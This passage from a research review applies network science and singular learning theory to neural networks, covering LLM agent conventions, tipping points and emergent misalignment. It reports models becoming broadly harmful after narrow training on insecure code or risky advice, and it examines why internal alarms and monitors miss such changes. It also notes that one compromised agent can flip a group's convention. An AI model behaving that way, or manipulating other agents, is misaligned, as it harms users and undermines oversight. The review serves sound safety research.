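| ResNeXt, an improved ResNet | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| Random wiring, Watts–Strogatz recipe | 79.0% | 80.1% |

The randomly wired networks beat ResNeXt by about 0.6 points. Part of that gain may have other causes, because the networks had over 25% more weights and Xie and colleagues also dropped random links during training.

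The "small-world" label is misleading here as well. In the best setting, each node started with four neighbours on the ring, and the program then moved each link with a probability of 75%. A triangle of neighbours survives only if all three of its links stay in place, which happens one time in 64. The paper does not discuss this, but its settings imply that the best networks had lost most of the local clustering that defines a small world. In a test of smaller networks, purely random graphs also came within one percentage point of the best result. The weakest scale-free setting was about three points behind, but its nodes had only about two neighbours each on average, so the hubs may not have caused the gap.

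Xie and colleagues chose the recipe's settings by trying several and comparing their accuracy. Still, every ring without shortcuts did worse than its rewired versions.

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) looked for a general relation between a graph's structure and the accuracy of the neural network built from it. Each graph had 64 nodes. A node stood for a group of neurons, and a link meant that two groups exchanged signals from one layer to the next. The researchers trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each of 3,942 graphs, then tested 52 of the graphs in larger networks on ImageNet.

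Accuracy varied fairly smoothly with clustering and path length, and was best at intermediate values of both. The fully connected network had an error of 33.3% on CIFAR-10, and the best graph had 32.1%. Part of that difference is due to chance, because the best graph was chosen from several thousand. Graphs in the region that worked well across all the architectures averaged 32.5%, so 0.8 points is a fairer estimate of the gain. On ImageNet, the best graphs gained 0.5 to 1.2 points.

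Jiaxuan You and colleagues also found the best graphs "surprisingly similar" to brain networks. Three graphs copied from cat and macaque cortex beat the fully connected network by 0.3 to 0.6 points. However, none of the three falls inside the region that worked well across architectures (clustering from 0.43 to 0.50 and path lengths from 1.82 to 2.28).

The team found that region by training the networks first, so they did not predict where it would be. They came closest to a prediction when they compared results across tasks. A graph's results in the small CIFAR-10 network had a correlation of 0.66 with its results in a much larger network on ImageNet, so the small network's results account for a little under half of the variation in the larger network's. *Graph-based Neural Architecture Search with Operation Embeddings* (2021) also reports that path length and clustering correlate with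 performance.

Jiaxuan You and colleagues made the sparser networks wider to keep the amount of computation equal. Moving away from the fully connected graph therefore changed the path length, clustering, number of links and width together, so the correlation doesn't show that the shape of the graph caused the gain.

### Sparse language models

The strongest recent results come from Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks*. Like Mocanu's team, they delete weak links during training, but they decide where to add new ones based on the structure of the existing network. They favour pairs of neurons already connected by three-link routes through a close-knit group. *Cannistraci-Hebb Training on Ultra-Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) traces this rule to a method for predicting unobserved links in other complex networks.

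The team trained language models modelled on Meta's LLaMA with 30% of the usual connections. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

| Model size | All connections | 30%, random regrowth (Mocanu's method) | 30%, brain-inspired regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 26.56 | 31.77 | 28.12 |
| 130 million | 19.27 | 20.82 | 20.10 |
| 1 billion | 14.62 | 16.37 | 14.53 |

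The sparse model beat the dense one only at the largest size, where its loss was 0.006 lower. The paper gives no error range for this comparison, so it is safer to call the result a tie. Matching a dense language model with 30% of its connections is still impressive, and the improvement over random regrowth is much larger, at 0.12.

It is less clear how much of that improvement came from network science. With 1% of connections on CIFAR-10, an earlier version of the method, which always added the highest-scoring links, reached 59.1% accuracy, below the 62.7% reached by regrowing links at random. The new version reached 70.0%, against 62.9% for the dense network. It chooses links at random, with higher-scoring links more likely to be picked, and makes several other changes. The score seems to help only when combined with a good deal of randomness.

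These experiments support the broad expectation that networks can do well with sparse, brain-like wiring, but that expectation was not quantitative. Nobody used a graph measure to forecast a network's accuracy before training any networks. The evidence for particular layouts is inconsistent. Mocanu's networks seemed to become scale-free as they improved, yet Zhang and colleagues report that small-world layouts are generally a better starting point than scale-free ones. Graphics chips are built for dense layers, so sparse ones often save less time than the number of connections suggests. The sparse networks in You et al. ran slower than the fully connected version.

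### The naming game

Network scientists had a much more specific theory for groups. In the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 and physicists later simplified, agents have to agree on a name for something without a leader or a vote. Two agents meet at random, and one says a name from its list. If the listener already has that name, both delete all other names from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. After enough meetings, all the agents use the same name.

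Physicists also worked out how long agents take to reach consensus. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of meetings needed grows as N^(3/2) for N agents, so a group four times as large needs eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per agent.

The theory also covers committed agents, who always say the same name. Suppose everyone uses A except for a few agents committed to B. An ordinary agent that hears B becomes undecided, and switches to B only if it hears B again before it hears A. If B is rare, the agent will almost certainly hear A first and go back to A. But undecided agents sometimes say B themselves, so with enough committed agents, indecision spreads until everyone uses B. The share of committed agents needed is between 10% and 40% of the group, depending on the version of the theory. In a 2018 experiment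 with people, it was about 25%.

### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested these ideas on three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Baronchelli had also worked on the original theory and the experiments with people. Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each meeting, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt described its last five meetings but did not mention a wider group.

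All four models settled on a shared letter, and the success rate followed roughly the same curve as in the theory. Three of them took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents had no clear preference. In theory, every letter should have an equal chance. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents without any memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third meeting, they chose it about 56% of the time.

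The bias came from how the agents responded to their experiences. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings amplified the difference until most groups settled on M. An evaluator who had asked one agent for its preference would have missed this bias.

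The team then added committed agents to groups that had already agreed on a convention. The convention collapsed once there were enough committed agents, but the share needed varied from 2% in one case (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67% in another. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned one convention without any committed agents.

### Replications in 2026

One worry is that the models had read about these experiments and were repeating what they had read. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, looked into this with twelve open models, most of them small. Conventions formed reliably in ten. Bin Tareaf tested nine of those for tipping, with committed minorities of 10% to 40%:

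| Group | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| Theory | 10% to 40%, depending on the version |
| People | About 25% |
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | From no committed agents to 67% |
| Bin Tareaf, two models | 20% |
| Bin Tareaf, two models | 30% |
| Bin Tareaf, three models | 40% |
| Bin Tareaf, two models | Did not tip at 40% |

At first, the agents seemed to agree mainly because they all saw the names in the same order and favoured the same ones. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery's team had already shuffled the list, so a shared order can't explain their results. Small changes to the prompt could still have large effects. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it used a table.

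The appearance of conventions and tipping points is close to an advance prediction, since the theory was published long before anyone tested it on language models. But the success was only qualitative, and it was not very surprising. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that after a first meeting, an agent kept its letter 99% of the time if it had matched its partner's and changed it 97% of the time if it hadn't. Agents that behave like this can be expected to agree eventually. The numerical prediction, a range of 10% to 40%, failed because some groups fell well below it and others well above it.

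### Calculating what a group will do

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the same group of researchers replaced the simple naming game with a theory based on measured responses. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. The team measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every one of them. If x_k is the share of agents with history k, then in a very large group

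dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i ends up with history k after meeting one with history j. The first term counts agents that leave history k, and the sum counts those that arrive. Solving the equation shows which word wins.

In simulations, small groups could settle on either word, but larger ones nearly always chose the one the theory predicted. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 63% of the time at the smallest size shown and every time at the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The simple naming game did much worse, and was far off for 5 of 11 word pairs even with Phi-4, the model it fitted best.

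This is an independent calculation, and the most precise result in this area, because it derives the group's behaviour from single agents without fitting anything to the group. One important limit is that the large simulations used the stored response probabilities instead of running thousands of live models. Live and simulated groups did agree closely in tests at sizes small enough to run live.

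Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, added committed agents to the equations and reproduced the tipping points in their simulations. The threshold ranges from a few per cent to a majority, depending on both the old and new conventions. A group that resists one new convention may therefore adopt another easily, sometimes by way of a third.

### When a group is too large to agree

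De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, let every agent see the opinions of the whole group. The two options were arbitrary, and one randomly chosen agent at a time could change its mind. Let m be the share of agents in favour of the first option minus the share against it. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

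P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The fitted number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 2 and 75% of the group favours the first option, an agent chooses it 88% of the time. The formula is the same as for the mean-field magnet at the start of the report, with β in place of 4J/T. When β is below 1, the group stays divided.

Complete agreement requires a stronger force. When everyone agrees, the chance that an agent nevertheless picks the other option is about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is below one if

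β > ½ ln N,

which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, the time needed to reach full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that β usually fell as groups grew. It crossed the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For the first two models, the time to agreement rose steeply near those sizes, as the theory implies. The threshold is calculated independently, but the theory does not explain why β falls. The researchers compared these limits with the roughly 200 relationships that a person can supposedly maintain, but maintaining relationships is very different from choosing between two arbitrary labels.

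The fall in β has not appeared in newer models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents running GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. The same formula fitted, but β stayed stable or rose slightly with group size. Even a constant β implies a limit on how large a group can reach unanimity, about 400 agents for a β of 3 and about 3,000 for a β of 4. Larger groups would still come very close to full agreement.

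In Flint Ashery's experiments, groups of up to 200 agents still reached agreement, even with a Llama 3 model the same size as the one whose groups stopped agreeing at about 30 agents in De Marzo's test. The rules of interaction probably explain the difference. Flint Ashery's agents met in pairs and built up a memory of what had worked, whereas De Marzo's agents had to respond to a long list of opinions. The maximum group size therefore depends on both the model and the set-up.

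### Running many agents together

A company that runs many copies of a model can't assume that the group will behave like a single copy. It can measure how one copy responds to different histories and use that to calculate what a large group would do, which takes much less computation than running thousands of copies. This works when each copy has few options and a short memory, but open-ended conversation has far too many possible histories to measure.

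The company also cannot rely on a standard safety margin, such as the 25% found in people. A single faulty or compromised agent may be enough to change a weak convention, so the company should test each important convention against several alternatives, using the model, prompt and group size it plans to deploy. It would also be wise to repeat the tests after every model update, because tipping points differ greatly between versions of Llama.

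Nearly all this evidence comes from identical agents that choose between arbitrary words and can meet any other agent. Real systems often mix models, and some agents may never communicate directly. Researchers have begun to study groups with limited communication. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on networks where each has three neighbours, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) tests larger groups using stored responses. Real tasks also usually have better and worse answers. An agent that can check an answer may be harder to sway than one choosing between arbitrary words, but the naming game can't measure the difference.

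## Tools proposed for safety work

Some researchers think complex systems science can help AI safety even where it makes no precise predictions. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that neural networks, the companies that build them and the research community are all complex systems. A network spreads each function over many weak, non-linear connections, and nobody designs its inner workings by hand. They concluded that lessons from other complex and dangerous technologies should apply to AI.

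Hendrycks and Woodside's main lesson is that studying each part of a system separately is not enough, because the parts affect one another. Safety engineers used to explain an accident as a chain of events with a root cause at the start. Many industries now look for contributing factors instead, such as tight deadlines, missing backup systems and staff who ignore alarms after too many false ones. Hendrycks and Woodside compare these factors to smoking, which raises the risk of cancer even though nobody can prove that it caused a particular case. They therefore prefer many partial safeguards to a search for one complete solution.

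They took other lessons from *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book of maxims, including that examining a system's structure doesn't normally reveal how it will fail, and that a larger version of a small system behaves differently. Hendrycks made much the same case in a later textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. Its section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* warns that safe small systems may not stay safe when developers scale them up, because new behaviours can "switch on". It also says to expect side effects from interventions, and that making AI safe will probably take trial and error. The textbook concludes that safety is a "wicked problem", which needs continuing effort rather than a single solution.

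### Advice or prediction?

Hendrycks and Woodside say that complex systems theory can predict as well as explain. One of their examples is that a department in a large organization often puts its own goals before those of the whole. Safety researchers later worried that a trained network might pursue a goal its developers never intended. The two problems are similar, but the observation about departments doesn't specify which networks would do this, when or how often, so it is too vague to count as an advance prediction.

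The maxims about size are sensible, but they don't help anyone predict whether a particular large model will be safe either. Besides the warning about larger versions, the book states that every complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked. Together, these maxims imply that a safe small model is necessary but not sufficient for a safe large one.

The warning about studying parts separately is also too broad, because breaking a system into parts can work as long as the theory includes how the parts interact. Epidemiologists build useful models of outbreaks from simple rules about how one person infects another, and researchers have used the measured responses of one AI agent to calculate what large groups of agents will do.

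The best reply is that these lessons are for people who must act before a good theory exists. A ship needs lifeboats even if nobody can predict how it might sink. Similarly, if a network's failures are hard to foresee, it makes sense to use monitoring, backups and gradual release instead of perfecting a single safeguard. This defends the lessons well as engineering advice, but not as predictions. The advice is also limited because it relies on trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors.

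A more ambitious argument is that large networks may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If so, tracing a network's individual circuits would never give reliable forecasts, although a few coarse averages might. Nobody has shown that the behaviours that matter for safety are irreducible. There are also other reasons to look for good coarse measurements. Simon and colleagues argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables worth describing.

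### Counting effective weights

One candidate for such a variable comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed and set out in a 2009 book. The theory is Bayesian, so it doesn't choose a single set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability, proportional to

(prior probability) × e^(−nL),

where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss. The total probability of a whole region of similar settings determines the region's free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of that total. A lower free energy therefore means a more probable region. For large n, Watanabe's formula is approximately

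F = nL + λ ln n + c,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and c collects the smaller terms. The first term favours accurate solutions, and the second penalizes solutions that require precisely chosen weights.

The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures how much precision a solution requires. Suppose the loss may rise by at most ε above its minimum. The volume of weight settings that meet this condition shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets smaller. These examples have two weights, u and v, which can vary within fixed limits:

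| Rise in loss | Settings that keep the rise below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc with an area proportional to ε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | A strip with a width proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| None | All settings | 0 |

In the second row, an increase in u can cancel a decrease in v, so the data determine only one combination of the two weights. Each direction that the data determine in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to λ, so 2λ is an effective number of weights. In classical statistics, the data determine all d parameters and λ is d/2. Neural networks can usually compute the same function with many different weights, so their λ can be much smaller than d/2. Statisticians call such models singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Edmund Lau and co-authors, applies the same idea to the area around one particular solution,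 such as a trained network.

### The pentagon and the hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network small enough to solve exactly. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and good solutions form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six but requires three more numbers to be fixed, which adds 1.5 to λ.

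| Solution | Loss L | λ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

Putting these values into the formula gives the free energies:

| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | Pentagon, by about 34 to 1 |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | About equal |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | Hexagon, by about 1,700 to 1 |

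With 400 examples, the theory predicts that the pentagon is more probable than the hexagon, even though the pentagon's loss is 43% higher. The penalty for complexity grows only as the logarithm of the number of examples, while the benefit of a lower loss grows in proportion to that number, so the hexagon eventually becomes more probable. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch would come at 601 examples. When they drew random weight settings from the Bayesian distribution, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

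They did not fit anything to these samples, so this is an impressive independent calculation. But it depends noticeably on c, which they estimated roughly from the prior. If c were the same for both solutions, the switch would come at about 445 examples.

The result also concerns Bayesian sampling rather than ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, they never saw it switch from a pentagon to a hexagon. They did see other sudden changes, such as from a square to a pentagon, after starting the runs close to a square to make such changes more likely. The loss levelled off at values that matched known polygons, and the estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped.

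### Is ordinary training Bayesian?

In the formula, the preferred solution changes because the number of examples grows, but in a training run like Chen and colleagues', the dataset stays the same while the weights change. The formula includes neither a learning rate nor a number of training steps, so it can't predict when in a run a change will happen.

Gradient descent also follows a single path. The Bayesian distribution can shift most of its probability to a distant region while a training run stays where it is, because the run would have to pass through higher loss to reach the better region. Chen and colleagues note that such barriers may prevent a Bayesian switch from appearing in training. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that every sudden change in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though the reverse need not hold. Their calculations were inconclusive for two of the changes they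 observed.

Wang and Murfet (2026) say in *Patterning* that there is some evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds the solutions that the Bayesian distribution favours, but they still call this a hypothesis. If it is wrong, λ could still be a useful description of a trained network, because it can be measured without knowing how training produced that network. But the free-energy formula could not then be used to predict what the network will learn next.

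### Stages in small transformers

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly. The usual estimate comes from adding random noise to the trained weights while the gradient and an artificial spring pull them back. If T is the strength of the noise, expressed as a temperature, then

estimated λ = (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)/T.

This works because each stiff direction of a system has an average energy of T/2, a standard result in physics. The loss of a network with ten stiff directions would rise by 5T on average, so the estimate would be 5.

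Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed this estimate through the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000, had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. The team divided training into stages wherever the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in what the network did. For the language model, they found:

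| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common three- and four-token phrases, and starts using word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The λ curve was a reasonable way to choose the boundaries because the team didn't need to know in advance which abilities to look for. Runs with different random starts gave similar stages. However, the team found the stages and matched them to abilities after the fact. The theory did not predict that induction heads would form after step 8,500, and a team that tries many measures of behaviour is likely to find some change in almost any long stretch of training. Howe's alarm for induction heads, described under sudden new abilities, was a stronger test because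 Howe recorded the rule before running new networks.

The second transformer shows why stages might interest safety researchers. In its third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a weakness that the ordinary test loss did not reveal. The estimated λ fell during those stages, as it did in the third stage of the language model. In the standard transitions in Watanabe's theory, the loss falls and λ rises. The formula allows λ to fall if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They also say they have not shown that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour.

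### Choosing data to change what a network learns

More recently, researchers have tried to predict the effect of an intervention. In physics, a magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines a similar quantity for a language model with 3 million weights. A small change in the training data takes the place of the magnetic field, and the response is the change in how much one part of the network, such as an attention head, affects the loss.

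Researchers can estimate this response without retraining. They shake the weights of one head many times and record the loss on all text and the loss on a single token. The susceptibility is

−Cov(loss on all text, loss on the token − loss on all text),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If shaking a head harms the prediction of "Okafor" after a repeated "Ms" far more than it harms other predictions, the head is probably important for copying names. With this method, the researchers could separate groups of heads already known to do different jobs.

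Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation to choose training data that would produce a desired internal change. If 1% more text of a certain kind raises some internal quantity by 0.2, raising it by 0.6 would take about 3% more, provided the response stays proportional. With many kinds of text and many parts of the network, the same step becomes a matrix calculation.

In the small language model, giving more weight to the tokens the calculation selected made the induction heads form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed the heads or prevented them from forming. This is not very surprising, because the tokens mostly came from repeated patterns, and training on repetition should help a network learn to copy.

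In their other experiment, a harder test, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge sequences of brackets, using data on which two rules gave the same answers. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The rules disagree about ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't nested. Among solutions with the same loss, the Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower λ. They calculated which examples would raise λ for one rule more than for the other and changed the training data accordingly. This shifted the share of networks that learned each rule.

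This result comes closest to predicting what a network will learn, because the theory gave the direction of the change before retraining. It did not give the training step at which the change would happen, and the prediction and the test appeared in the same paper. The result matters for safety because two models can score equally well in training and then behave differently on new inputs. So far, the method has worked on tasks where the researchers already knew which alternatives to look for.

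### From millions of weights to billions

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to group the text patterns that a language model with 14 million weights responds to. It found 510 clusters that people could interpret. About half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks a network's activity into simpler parts. The clusters also held together when the researchers measured them in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This agreement suggests that the method detects something real, but identifying these patterns does not yet predict how a network will behave.

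*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a more demanding test on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Earlier studies had applied λ to models with up to 9 billion weights, but had no independently identified mechanism to compare it with. Ji and colleagues first used interventions to find the parts of the model that match closing brackets to opening ones. Then, at 154 points in training, they compared the effect of removing each of the model's 144 components with the shape of the loss around that component.

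Ji and colleagues found that, with the standard settings, the noise used in the usual estimates moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this dominated the estimate, which then reflected the researchers' settings rather than the model. Ji and colleagues therefore limited the noise to a region where the predictions stayed the same.

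Within that region, they measured the curvature of the loss for each component. Changes in total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of which component was changing. Another measure, which counts the tightly constrained directions and is closer to λ, was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of components that were already part of the bracket mechanism.

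The comparison matters partly because the two research groups are separate. Daniel Murfet, of the research organization Timaeus, co-wrote the studies by Chen, Hoogland and Wang described above, while Ji and colleagues work at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their results support a link between the shape of the loss and the model's mechanisms, but much of that link involves ordinary curvature, which researchers could measure before singular learning theory.

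*From Global to Local* (2025) checks estimates of λ using networks without non-linear functions, for which the true value is known. The networks had between 100,000 and 100 million weights, and sampling methods that adapt their step sizes gave the best estimates. This is the right kind of test, but its error rates may not hold for language models. Chen and colleagues' estimator gave some very flat solutions negative values, which are impossible for λ, but still ranked the solutions correctly.

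Singular learning theory draws mainly on geometry and Bayesian statistics, so only part of the credit belongs to complex systems science. The theory takes the idea of free energy from statistical physics, and the susceptibility calculation comes from there more directly. Most of this work would also fit Krakauer's narrow definition, because λ depends on how a network represents the structure of its data.

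### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors reported that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. If the change is abrupt, researchers might be able to treat it as a phase transition and find an order parameter. The most direct choice is the share of harmful answers. A quantity inside the network would be more convenient, because developers could track it at every training step without asking the model hundreds of questions.

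Edward Turner and co-authors reported such an internal signal in 2025. They trained a very small add-on to a language model, called an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. During training, the direction of the adapter's weights changed sharply around the time the model became misaligned.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same signal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion weights. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To detect a turn, they compared the adapter's position with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. Their measure is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely.

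The model did become misaligned, but the signal did not reliably predict it. A sharp turn appeared at about step 200 in the first phase, but it did not match the change in the model's answers and did not appear again in the later phases. The adapter's path also wavered throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse. The team studied only one model in detail, so the signal may still work for other models.

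Rao and colleagues also found that one of their own results was misleading. Training on just 40 examples of safe advice had seemed to correct the model and make it resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. A monitor tested only on the original data might have detected the change in length rather than the change in values.

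The share of harmful answers can be misleading too. Rao and colleagues asked eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. Suppose the average score falls steadily and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10:

| Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
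|---|---|
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |

A steady decline then looks like a sudden change, as with all-or-nothing scoring of abilities. To show a real phase transition, researchers would need to compare the underlying scores across models of several sizes.

### What an alarm has to get right

A correct physical theory can still make a poor alarm, partly because an alarm needs a known error rate, which usually has to come from tests on many networks. Suppose a developer checks a model at 154 points in training, as Ji and colleagues did, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 79%. None of the experiments above measured how often λ or a susceptibility would miss a harmful change or falsely signal one.

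An alarm also has to work on models trained in other ways. Watanabe's theory applies to losses based on the probability of the data, and λ is strictly defined only at a minimum. Developers often stop training a large model before it reaches a minimum, then train it further with rewards, which generally doesn't involve such a loss. Researchers can still run the estimator on such a model, but the theory no longer guarantees what the result means.

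The hardest requirement is linking a signal to behaviour that matters. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tested a warning signal based on the distance from a calculated critical point, using a network that learns from unlabelled images. When the researchers switched to very small batches, the signal after 25 batches was clearly different from that of a normal run, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. But performance then improved, so the signal detected a change without indicating whether it was harmful.

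λ has the same blind spot as weight spectra: swapping "yes" and "no" in every training answer would leave λ unchanged. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by measuring λ or susceptibilities on chosen inputs, such as dangerous requests, and then checking what happens when they remove the parts of the network that stand out.

Outsiders may not be able to use these tools. In *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, a talk on forecasting AI behaviour, Rish (2023) distinguishes between watching a network's training from the inside and extrapolating from its published results. As an example of the first, Rish says that large early swings in the loss can be a sign that grokking will follow. Estimating λ and susceptibilities also requires inside access, because it involves the weights, suitable data and many evaluations of the loss. A regulator without that access would have to rely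 on the developer or on tests of the finished model.

An imperfect alarm could still help a developer decide which versions of a model to examine first. Hendrycks and Woodside advise using overlapping safeguards, and two alarms that each miss 20% of harmful changes would together miss only 4% if their failures were independent. But alarms based on λ, curvature and susceptibility all measure the same loss surface, so they would probably miss many of the same changes. Combining one of them with direct tests of what the model does would be safer.
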